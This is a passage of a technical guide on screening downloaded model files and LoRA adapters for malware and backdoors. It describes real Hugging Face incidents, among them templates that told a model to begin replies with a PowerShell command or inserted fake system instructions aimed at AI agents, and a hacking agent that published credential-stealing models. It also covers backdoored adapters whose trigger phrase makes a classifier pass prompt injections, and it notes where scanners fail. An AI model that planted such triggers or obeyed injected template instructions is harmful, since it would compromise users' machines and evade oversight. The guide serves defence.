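| 4. Compare stated and actual length | Megabytes of data after the last tensor | Data hidden inside the tensors |
| 5. Read the template and settings | An undocumented order to the model, or a condition on the user's words | Harmful wording that looks like normal guidance |
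| 6. Run malware scanners | A match with a known harmful program | New or disguised programs, and plain-text instructions |
| 7. Load in a sandbox with no network | An attempt to start a command shell or contact an outside address | Code that waits for a certain date, input or operating system |

### Allowed formats and custom code

The company's adapter may contain only safetensors for the weights, JSON for the settings, and plain text for the template and readme. The check has to examine each file's contents because files with the same extension can have different formats. For example, a .bin file may or may not be a pickle.

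If the platform refused pickle files, it would turn away honest uploaders. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers of these files included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The company can ask its contractor for safetensors, but the platform may have to accept pickle and rely on the later checks.

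Safetensors removes only the risk of code in the weights file, so a folder in that format still needs the later checks.

To guard against custom code, the company should leave trust_remote_code off so that the loading library won't run Python files from the model's folder. It should also search the folder for scripts, because Infosecurity Magazine reported flaws in diffusers that bypassed that setting. An adapter for a well-known base model needs no code, so the company can refuse any code that comes with one.

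Some models need custom code, and a programmer has to read all of it. The programmer should reject code that downloads more code, because the stored hashes don't cover what is downloaded later.

### Two cases where the danger was outside the weights

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation on Hugging Face named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says that the imitation's description copied OpenAI's almost word for word but added an instruction for users to run a script.

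The script printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker could change the command at any time without editing the repository, so pinning the commit would not have protected users.

The imitation repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns of automatically generated names. HiddenLayer also found six other repositories with a nearly identical script. Hugging Face has since removed the imitation repository.

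A check for custom code would have stopped this download straight away, because the folder contained a batch file and a loader script. Tests of the weights would have found nothing wrong, and the download count would have been misleading.

The software security company JFrog disclosed the second case, a set of harmful uploads by an AI agent, on 24 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. The agent, a hacking tool called ARTEX running on GPT-5.4, published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model. The settings file directed the loading library to Python files that collected passwords and access tokens from the server. With trust_remote_code turned on, this happened before the library read any weights. Two pickle files in the folder contained the same code.

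Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own keys. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, posted a model with no weights, so a pickle scanner would have had nothing to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning for this model but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

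The stolen data went to a Hugging Face repository, so a firewall that allowed all traffic to Hugging Face would not have stopped it. ThreatRoundup advises letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. The company's production servers can't reach Hugging Face at all.

### How scanners judge pickle files

A pickle scanner identifies the functions that a file would import and checks their names against a list of dangerous functions, a list of harmless ones, or both. Hugging Face displays the imported names beside each pickle file and highlights any that look suspicious. It maintains its lists on a best-effort basis.

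Judging a function by its name causes false alarms, because the same function can have harmless and harmful uses. The usual example is getattr, a standard Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Many image-recognition models use it to find their own prediction function, but an attacker can use it to find a function that runs system commands. Both files import getattr, so a scanner that only checks names must flag both files or neither.

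JFrog examined all the models on Hugging Face that a pickle scan had labelled "unsafe", and judged more than 96% of the labels to be false alarms. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but Qin and colleagues, working independently, checked the 21 files labelled "unsafe" in their sample and found all of them harmless.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on which files a study uses. Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 685 harmless pickle files that had no valid scan result on the hub. It flagged 22.8% of those it managed to scan. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, used another collection, and PickleScan flagged 16 of 252 harmless files, or 6.3%.

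Scanners also miss harmful files. PickleScan missed 5 of the 84 files labelled malicious in Ali and Case's collection, though one of the five turned out to be harmless. JFrog describes a model labelled "safe" that called an ordinary-looking library function, which then downloaded a second, malicious model. PickleScan itself has had flaws, which is one reason to rescan stored versions.

A better scanner checks how a file uses each function. Qin and colleagues' tool, DITTO, simulates the pickle instructions without running any risky ones. It then passes the steps that involve unfamiliar functions to a language model, which checks whether they look like normal model loading. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO flagged every malicious file and 0.7% of the harmless ones.

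If 9,300 of the platform's adapters are harmless pickle files, a false alarm rate of 22.8% would give its staff about 2,100 files to review, and a rate of 0.7% would give them 65. However, Qin and colleagues assembled the test files themselves, and a new kind of attack might do better against DITTO. The attacker also controls part of the text that the language model reads.

Another option is a restricted loader, which allows only listed functions and stops if a file calls any other. PyTorch, the library behind most pickle models, has worked this way by default since version 2.6. Restricted loaders also reject some harmless models. In Ali and Case's tests, a restricted loader called PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files but also refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

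### Comparing stated and actual length

A safetensors or GGUF file has a header that lists the position and size of each tensor, so a short program can work out where the file should end. If the data section starts at byte D, and tensor i starts oᵢ bytes into that section and is sᵢ bytes long, the expected length is

L = D + maxᵢ(oᵢ + sᵢ).

The company's adapter holds 6,815,744 numbers at two bytes each, so its tensors take up 13,631,488 bytes. The part of the file before the tensors takes up another 17,200 bytes, for a total of 13,648,688 bytes, which matches the manifest.

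Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that safetensors loaders make this comparison themselves and refuse a file that doesn't match. Programs that run GGUF files read only the parts that the header points to, so the recipient has to check the length separately. A few bytes of padding at the end are normal.

Comparing the file size with the model's description also helps. Ali and Case found a malicious upload that was supposed to be a model with about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kB. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it.

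Researchers showed in 2021 that data can be hidden inside the tensors, where a length check can't find it. The data does nothing until another program extracts it.

### Reading the chat template and settings

Most chat templates contain conditions, for example to format a user's message differently from the model's reply, so a condition alone isn't suspicious. A reviewer should look for conditions that depend on what the user writes, and for commands, web addresses or instructions to the model that the maker hasn't documented.

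The company can compare the contractor's template with the base model's template and ask about every difference. This takes a few minutes because the contractor's file is only 3,204 bytes. The reviewer should read every template in the stored version, because Pillar Security (2025) showed that a hub page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a harmful one. When Pillar Security reported this, Hugging Face and the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, did not treat it as a flaw in their platforms, so users had to check the files themselves.

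Staff can't read 100,000 templates, but most will be copies, so the platform could hash every template and have staff read only the new ones. For *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson collected the templates from roughly 156,000 GGUF files in early 2026. After removing duplicates, only about 50 distinct templates were worth reading. Downloading about the first 20 MB of each file was enough, because the templates are near the start.

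Hodgkinson found no malicious templates and described the threat as plausible but unexploited. Attackers were using it by November.

A template can also be used to attack the software that processes it. The first model in the JFrog case contained a template written to run code on the server. The transformers library processes templates in a restricted mode that blocks this, but some servers process them without this restriction.

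### Malware scanners and the labels on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the hub scans files at every commit. The hub runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and a separate pickle scan covers attacks written as pickle instructions, which ClamAV doesn't detect. The hub also shows results from Protect AI and JFrog. HiddenLayer reports that it has sent files to VirusTotal for further malware scanning.

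The commercial scanners differ in how they treat code inside a model. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that such code isn't always malicious, so JFrog's scanner extracts it and looks for harmful use. Protect AI flags any ability to run code, whatever its purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. An issue is a finding that the scanner labels unsafe or suspicious, so those 51,700 models were not necessarily malicious. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models with a "suspicious" label, including popular ones, and warned that users learn to ignore the label.

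*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a small test with models in Keras, a format that can hold short Python functions. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners both flagged models with harmless functions. Protect AI's scanner also missed one model that opened a command shell.

According to Hugging Face, a file may have no label because its scan has not started, has not finished or has failed. Among 10,125 files that might have contained pickle, Qin and colleagues found 1,266 with no valid scan result, and at least 685 of those were pickle files.

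An "unsafe" label on a model hub doesn't always block downloads. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a fake LoRA adapter that ran harmful code when loaded. On 5 May 2026 it was labelled "unsafe", but anyone could still download it. The company should record the hub's labels as verdicts, with the date and the scanner's name, and also run scanners on its own stored copy.

### Loading the model in a sandbox

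A sandbox is an isolated machine where harmful code can do little damage. The company loads the adapter there with the same software it uses in production, runs the model on a few questions, and records the process's requests to the operating system. Loading the adapter without running the model would miss some harmful code. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face in spring 2026, 19 acted only when the model ran.

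Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, links each request to the part of the model that caused it. It then compares the sequence of requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Reading a password file doesn't count as harmful by itself, but sending its contents to an outside address does.

Harmful code can't send anything out without a network, so the company should count any attempt to connect as a failed screening. A safetensors adapter running from local storage has no reason to use the network.

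ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless files in the test collection, but it missed 37 of the 84 labelled malicious:

- 23 ran without doing anything the tool counts as harmful. Most only printed a message, as a researcher's demonstration might.
- 9 needed Windows or software packages that the sandbox didn't have. ModelShield caught five of them once the packages were installed.
- 4 were broken and failed before doing anything.
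- 1 was harmless and had the wrong label.

A sandbox should have the same operating system and packages as the machines it protects. Even then, it won't reveal code that runs only on a particular input or at a later date.

File scanners and sandboxes make different mistakes, so Ali and Case recommend using both. Four file scanners together flagged 565 models in a sample of 10,000, but only 8 of those were malicious. ModelShield caught 5 of the 8. It typically takes about 12 seconds per model, and one copy can process roughly 4,900 models a day, so the platform would need about three weeks to screen all 100,000 adapters on one machine.

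### The Mir2k uploads

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, all in GGUF format, from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day, though the number of people affected may be lower.

The Mir2k account uploaded two of the models, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected soon. The other two offered "uncensored" models, which Mir2k uploaded on 22 and 24 November, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026).

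Each model file had an 11.47 MB Windows program after its last tensor. The program could steal browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and give the attacker control of the computer. Nothing in the model file started the program. The chat templates were still clean, and the models answered normally.

On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new templates added a message in French that told the model to begin every reply with a command. If a user copied this command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, the command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

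Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alarm on the files. Other checks would have caught the attack at each stage:

| Stage | Checks that would catch it | Checks that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 22–24 November: the files arrive with a program after the last tensor | Comparing stated and actual length | Template review, and watching for harmful activity in a sandbox |
| 26 November: the templates change | Comparing hashes with the stored manifest; reading the new template | A template review done before the change |
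| After the change: replies begin with a command | Reading the model's replies in a test conversation | A sandbox that records only system activity |

The length check only counts bytes, so it works however the attacker packs the program. Someone glancing at the file size would probably miss the program, because a 9-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up about 4.5 GB and the program would add only about 0.25%.

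Pinning would have protected users from the new template, but their copies would still have contained the program, which was in the files from the start.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model with no hidden program. When a user's message contained a common phrase such as "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script, aimed at AI agents that could run commands. A length check would not detect this instruction, but a person reading the template would see it.

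Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, that downloads had reached 2,807 by 28 November, and that one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another site for sharing models.

Five models out of 3.27 million shouldn't be read as the total on the hub. Düzgün searched for harmful templates and data hidden in GGUF files. Ali and Case searched for code that runs when a model loads or answers, and found their 41 among 105,000 recent uploads.

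### Rebuilding a clean file

A recipient can remove hidden data and a harmful template from a model file without changing its weights. Düzgün released an open-source tool, gguf-radar, that does this for GGUF files and never runs the model. A rebuild involves these steps:

1. Read the header and list every tensor's name, type, shape and position.
2. Write a new header with only the settings the model needs, and put in a template that someone has reviewed.
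3. Copy the bytes of each listed tensor into the new file, and end the file after the last one.
4. Hash every tensor in both files and confirm that each pair of hashes matches.

The last step shows that the weights are unchanged, even though the hash of the whole file is different. The clean file is recorded as a new version, and the original should be kept as evidence, marked so that nobody can run it.

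If the template is the only problem, the recipient does not need to edit the file. ThreatRoundup notes that users can override the file's template by supplying a reviewed one when they start the model.

For pickle files, the equivalent is converting them to safetensors. The converter has to read the pickle first, so it should run in the sandbox with a loader that refuses any function not on an approved list. Without that loader, harmful code in the pickle could run during conversion and alter the weights before the converter saves them.

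Rebuilding suits a file that contains stray data but comes from an otherwise trusted source. It's a poor way to make a model from someone like Mir2k safe, because a backdoor in the weights would pass into the rebuilt file unchanged. The company would do better to get the model from its original maker.

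## Testing weights for hidden behaviour

The contractor's adapter has passed the file checks but could still have a backdoor in its weights. Tests for backdoors are less reliable than file checks because nobody can read the weights to confirm the result.

### What ordinary evaluations can find

Most teams already run capability tests, which measure how well a model does its job, and safety tests, which measure how often it goes along with harmful requests. The company should run both on the base model with the adapter attached before trying anything more specialised. The results will show whether the adapter works well for customer support and reveal overt damage, such as the model helping with fraud much more often.

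Routine security tests can also expose a badly made backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues first built their insecure-code models with two trigger phrases, one for vulnerable code and one for safe code. When a prompt contained neither phrase, 40–70% of the models' programs still had vulnerabilities, which such a test would have found.

A well-made backdoor barely changes a model's scores on ordinary tests. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to sort prompts into harmless ones and prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions). Some of the adapters had a backdoor that made them label a prompt harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. On 116 ordinary test prompts, a clean adapter got 111 right and a backdoored one got 110. The backdoored adapter labelled all 60 injections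 in the test set harmless when the citation was placed in front of them.

Adding more random test prompts barely improves the chance of finding a hidden trigger. The trigger in the sleeper agent experiments is five tokens (pieces of text) long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 3 × 10²² five-token strings, and trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. The search is easier in practice because many backdoors respond to part of the trigger, but a test prompt still has to come close to it. Ordinary test sets are written to resemble ordinary use, so their writers have no reason to include such a string. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no feasible amount of testing is enough to detect some backdoors.

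Four methods look for backdoors more directly:

| Method | What the tester examines | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | The adapter's numbers, without running the model | Hundreds of adapters for the same base model, already known to be clean or poisoned | A score for the adapter |
| Trigger reconstruction | Text that the model repeats from its training data | The model files and enough computing power to run the model many times | A list of likely triggers |
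| Behavioural probes | Replies to prompts that contain suspicious phrases | A list of phrases and a definition of a bad reply | Phrases that change the replies |
| Runtime monitoring | The adapter's internal activity on each live prompt | A few dozen ordinary prompts and access to the running model | A decision to accept or refuse each prompt |

Researchers tested these methods mostly on backdoors they had planted themselves or taken from a benchmark. The results measure how well each method finds known kinds of backdoor, and a backdoor in weights uploaded by a stranger may be quite different.

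### Statistics of an adapter's weights

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix W by adding an update ΔW = sBA. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) looks for an unusual shape in that update. Ordinary training teaches an adapter many small things, but a backdoor is often one simple rule, such as "if this word appears, write that reply", which may dominate the update.

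Singular values make this measurable. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which turns one pattern in the input into one pattern in the output, and a singular value is the strength of one piece. An adapter of rank r has at most r of them that aren't zero, written σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. The detector calculates five statistics:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the update, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)
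- the top share, E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)
- the entropy, H = −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum of all the singular values
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

Suppose one update has singular values 8, 1 and 1, and another has 4, 3 and 3. The first has a top share of 0.8 and an entropy of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.64. The second has a top share of 0.4 and an entropy of about 1.09, close to the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for three values. The first looks more like a backdoor because its largest singular value makes up most of the total, but a harmless adapter that teaches a single narrow habit might show the same pattern.

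The detector takes these five statistics from each of four matrices in the model's attention mechanism, the part that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They are called the query, key, value and output matrices. This gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)),

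where z is the list of 20 numbers after rescaling, and w and b come from fitting the classifier to adapters whose status is known. An adapter that scores above a set threshold fails.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters per model. Each classifier then correctly sorted all 100 adapters in a test set that was not used to fit it, half of them harmless and half poisoned. No single statistic was as accurate, and the most useful one differed between models.

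The poisoned adapters used only two triggers, a rare string and a short phrase, and both appeared in the fitting data as well as the test data. The experiments applied the adapters at a single layer of the model, whereas adapters in practice often change every layer. As in the tests of the other three methods, the attacker didn't know about the detector. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch a new kind of backdoor.

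Lelle tested simpler weight statistics and got much less consistent results. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one statistic perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones. It measured how much the size of the update varied across the 196 matrices that the adapter changed. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, its AUC (the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one) fell from 1 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. The best of the 19 statistics reached 0.70 on the larger model and caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm.

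The statistic varies between clean adapters because training starts from different random numbers. On the smaller model, poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times this normal variation. On the larger model, the shift was only about a quarter of the normal variation, so a different random start affected the statistic more than the backdoor did.

The two studies' findings also differ on what a backdoor looks like. Concentration statistics, such as the top share, were nearly useless on Lelle's adapters. Poisoning had made the updates slightly larger across many matrices instead of concentrating them in one direction. Updates to the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately after the attention step, grew most, by 1.9–2.9%, compared with 0.4–1.4% for the attention matrices.

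Lelle then ran a backdoored adapter while replacing some of its internal activity with that of a clean one. Replacing the output of one type of feed-forward matrix in four middle-to-late layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%. Doing the same for the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%. The experiment compared only one pair of adapters, and Lelle didn't run the 20-number classifier. Still, if an adapter changes both attention and feed-forward matrices, a detector that reads only the attention matrices may miss the strongest signal.

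The TrojAI programme also found that weight analysis was significantly less effective on large, complex models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the programme to study backdoors. Outside teams built detectors, and evaluators tested them on models hidden from the teams. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes weight analysis as fast, and as most effective on smaller models when reference models are available.

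Lelle's statistic takes less than a second to compute on an ordinary processor, so the platform could score all 100,000 adapters in about 28 hours. Calibration takes much more work, since somebody has to train or collect known adapters for every base model. Lelle also found that thresholds depend on rank. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32.

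It could be worthwhile for a platform to do this work for its most popular base models, but it makes little sense for the company to train 500 adapters to check one. A ready-made classifier wouldn't work either, because the contractor's adapter changes only the query and value matrices (at rank 16 in 32 layers, which accounts for its 6,815,744 numbers), so half of the classifier's 20 inputs would be missing.

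### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, start from the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. They found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and those examples contain the trigger. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Leak. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. With no message to answer, the model often writes out one from its training data. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
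2. Find repeats. Remove standard text and duplicates, group similar outputs, and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Score. Cut those strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts.
4. Test. Put the ten most suspicious candidates in front of a new set of prompts and see whether the replies change.

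The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate x it is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [0.2 A(x, p) + 0.6 H(x, p) + 0.2 D(x, p)],

and a lower score is more suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. H measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and it drops when the model is about to give a fixed reply. It includes penalties so that a candidate doesn't score well just by making the model stop or repeat one token.

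D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt:

D(x, p) = (1 / (S ln V)) Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ),

where b₁, …, b_S are the first S tokens of the normal answer, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each with the candidate present, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate pushes the model towards a different answer, these probabilities fall and so does D.

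The final test depends on the kind of backdoor. For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the scanner asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the derivative of x². The answers normally have little in common. If a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

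The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught seven of the nine 8-billion-parameter Llama models that the team had backdoored through adapters, the group that most closely matches the company's adapter. It flagged none of 13 clean models on the fixed-reply test, although one was nearly flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

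In three of the five fixed-reply misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the hostile reply above the trigger. The model had memorised both, and the reply also strongly affected its behaviour. In the other two, and in the missed insecure-code model, the trigger was not in the list of repeated strings, so the later steps could not find it.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, since part of it is often enough to set off the hidden behaviour. In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. A working trigger is also much better evidence than a score, because the company can rerun it, show it to the contractor and ask for an explanation.

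Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT, an earlier detector from researchers who took part in TrojAI. BAIT found 77% of the backdoors in the Llama models, and the new scanner found 83%. BAIT did not finish scanning a small Gemma model within 24 hours. The team ran this comparison on its own models, so the results aren't independent evidence that the new scanner is better.

The TrojAI programme gives some independent support to the general approach. According to Reese and colleagues, methods that work backwards to a trigger were arguably the programme's most successful, especially as models grew, though they needed more computing power. But they still call large language models an unsolved problem, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, so there may be no short string to find.

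Microsoft gives similar warnings about its own scanner, which it recommends as one part of a broader defence. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply. It may miss other triggers, such as those a developer inserts to identify its own model. The scanner's final step also needs a separate test for each kind of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues built two, and neither would detect a support assistant that revealed another customer's order history.

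The company can easily generate 510 outputs for one adapter, but the platform would need to generate 51 million to cover all its adapters, before scoring any candidates.

### Probing with likely triggers

A simpler approach is to guess. The tester adds suspicious phrases to ordinary prompts and looks for changes in the replies. Its value depends on how close a guess has to be, which Lelle measured by putting 42 different phrases in front of the injection prompts. These are the results for the adapter with the most poisoned training data:

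| Phrase in front of the prompt | Injections labelled harmless |
|---|---|
| The trigger itself | 100% |
| A different RFC citation with a section number | 96% |
| An RFC citation without a section number | 90% |
| A citation of another standard, such as ISO or NIST, with a section number | 17% |
| A random rare phrase | 3% |

The adapter had learned to react to "RFC" and largely ignored the rest of the citation. A tester who tried only ISO and NIST citations would have seen a much weaker effect.

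With the same trigger and training method, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters instead learned to react to the word "per". In the two adapters where the backdoor worked reliably, phrases that began with "per" triggered it 84–90% of the time, compared with 6–10% for other phrases. Lelle's nonsense control, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked at least 85% of the time because the tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that begin with the same token. So even someone who knew the trigger couldn't have predicted which part of it a given model would learn to react to. Probes should therefore include common words as well as exotic ones.

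Lelle summarised the results with two numbers. If rᵢ is the share of bad results with phrase i, and there are m phrases, then

mean = (r₁ + … + rₘ) / m and gap = (largest rᵢ) − mean.

If one phrase out of 20 produces bad results 90% of the time and the others never do, the mean rate is only 0.045. The gap between the highest rate and the mean is 0.855, which points to a single effective phrase. If half the phrases worked, the mean would be higher and the gap smaller.

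On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both numbers perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones, even when Lelle left out the exact trigger and kept other RFC citations. Without RFC citations, and with thresholds that flagged none of the clean adapters, the gap caught 25 of the 30 and the mean caught 26. The missed adapters had relatively few poisoned training examples, and their backdoors worked only some of the time. The same thresholds correctly classified seven adapters on the 7-billion-parameter model and four on the Llama model. Probing thus carried over to other models better than weight statistics did, although only two of those 11 adapters were clean.

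Probing worked badly on a second trigger, a longer phrase in everyday English that claimed an administrator's permission. The adapters learned the phrase as a whole, and none of the unrelated groups of probes had an average success rate above 3%. Without probes that resembled the trigger, the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, which could not be told apart from a clean adapter's gap of 0.029. The mean did slightly better, flagging two of the three poisoned adapters, with the third right at the threshold.

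These tests also cast doubt on the threshold, a gap of 0.025 that Lelle had set from four clean adapters. With probes related to the new trigger included, the clean adapter in the second experiment had a gap of 0.031, so the method would have wrongly flagged it. Anyone who copies the method needs many more than four clean adapters to set a threshold.

A customer-support adapter is harder to probe than a classifier because it has no short list of possible answers. The company first has to decide what counts as a bad reply. It could look for new web addresses, unauthorised refunds, requests for passwords, sudden refusals, or the same reply to very different questions. It should also run every prompt through the base model without the adapter, to see which oddities the base model already produces.

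The company can start with phrases from its own business: product names, dates, competitors, complaint wording, other languages and the names of connected tools. Published triggers are also worth adding because they are free. Testing 200 phrases with each of 50 customer questions produces 10,000 replies, which takes less than three hours at one per second. A program can pick out the unusual replies for a person to read. The company should run at least some of the test inside the real support software as well as in a chat window.

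### Monitoring the adapter while it runs

Some backdoors will get past every test before release. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks each prompt as it arrives and refuses those that seem to contain a trigger. It needs no list of triggers and leaves the adapter unchanged.

It uses the way a LoRA adapter processes text. At each matrix that the adapter changes, the thin matrix A first compresses the signal for every token into a few numbers, and B then expands them again. Obidov and colleagues measure the size of the compressed signal. They found that a trigger tends to produce a spike, which is a very large value at one or a few tokens. If M is the largest value in the prompt and ā is the average, the spike score is

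s = M ln(1 + M / ā).

For example, a prompt with M = 6 and ā = 1 scores about 11.7. If the signal is high throughout, with M = 6 and ā = 5, the score is only about 4.7.

Before release, the monitor runs 40 ordinary prompts and finds the 5% of matrices whose scores vary least. Those are the places where a spike stands out best. For each new prompt it rescales the scores at these matrices, using their usual mean and variation, and averages them. It refuses the prompt if the average exceeds

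τ = median + 4.45 × MAD,

where the median comes from the 40 ordinary prompts and MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how far their scores typically lie from it.

Obidov and colleagues tested 75 backdoored adapters on five base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The monitor rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts that contained a trigger and let through 96.59% of an equal number that didn't. Its performance depended heavily on which matrices it monitored. It detected 81% of the triggers when it monitored all the matrices and 55% when it monitored a random 5%. A filter that checks the text for unusual words, without examining the model, detected 72%.

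Preparing the monitor takes about 12 seconds per adapter, and each check adds about 30 milliseconds. False alarms are a bigger problem. The threshold was meant to stop about one harmless prompt in 1,000, assuming the scores followed a normal distribution, but it stopped 34 in 1,000. At that rate, if the company receives 10,000 harmless messages a day, the monitor would refuse about 340 of them.

The 40 setup prompts came from a general collection of instructions. The company should instead use its own past customer messages, and far more than 40 of them, then measure the false alarm rate on messages it has set aside. It could also pass refused messages to a human agent, so that a false alarm delays the customer's answer rather than blocking it. The refused messages are worth keeping, because an odd phrase that several of them share is a candidate trigger to test.

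The monitor works only while the adapter is separate from the base model. Some teams merge the two to make the model run faster, which removes the separate signal from A. A customer who uses a model through an API can't read these signals either, though the provider can.

### Choosing tests for the company and the platform

The company has several days and one adapter, so it can run its ordinary evaluations, the probes and the trigger scanner before release, then monitor the adapter in use. It can skip weight statistics. The platform could score every adapter on its popular base models by weight statistics, then run the trigger scanner on the 1,000 that look most suspicious or have the most downloads. The leak step would then take 510,000 outputs instead of 51 million. The platform can use runtime monitoring only if it also runs the adapters for its users.

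The tests can give conflicting results. If the scanner finds a phrase that reliably produces harmful replies, a good score on weight statistics doesn't outweigh that finding. An alarm without a working trigger is harder to interpret, because it may be false, and even a real effect doesn't prove an attack. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural" trojans by themselves when they learn a false shortcut, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds. An outsider may be able to exploit such a shortcut in the same way as a planted backdoor. The company should therefore treat a harmful shortcut as a fault, but it shouldn't accuse the contractor of sabotage on that evidence alone.

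Each verdict should record the test version, the threshold, the random settings and the exact configuration, along with the list of probes or the adapters used for calibration. It should be worded as "no trigger found with these 200 phrases" rather than "clean", because none of these tests can show that weights have no hidden behaviour.

If a test does find a backdoor, the company should reject the version and ask for a new one trained from clean data. Repairing the existing version is unreliable. In the tests by Obidov and colleagues, further training on clean examples cut the rate at which triggers worked from 97% to 9%, but raised the rate of the same bad behaviour on prompts without a trigger from 3.2% to 7.8%. After several years of work on removal in TrojAI, Reese and colleagues still describe removal as an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing is left.

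## Choosing which combinations and converted copies to test

All the verdicts on the contractor's adapter come from tests with one base model at one precision. A team may load a second adapter, shrink the model to save memory, or move to a newer base model, any of which can change how the model behaves. Approval should therefore be tied to the configuration identifier of the setup that runs, not to the adapter alone.

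### Adapters that pass alone can fail together

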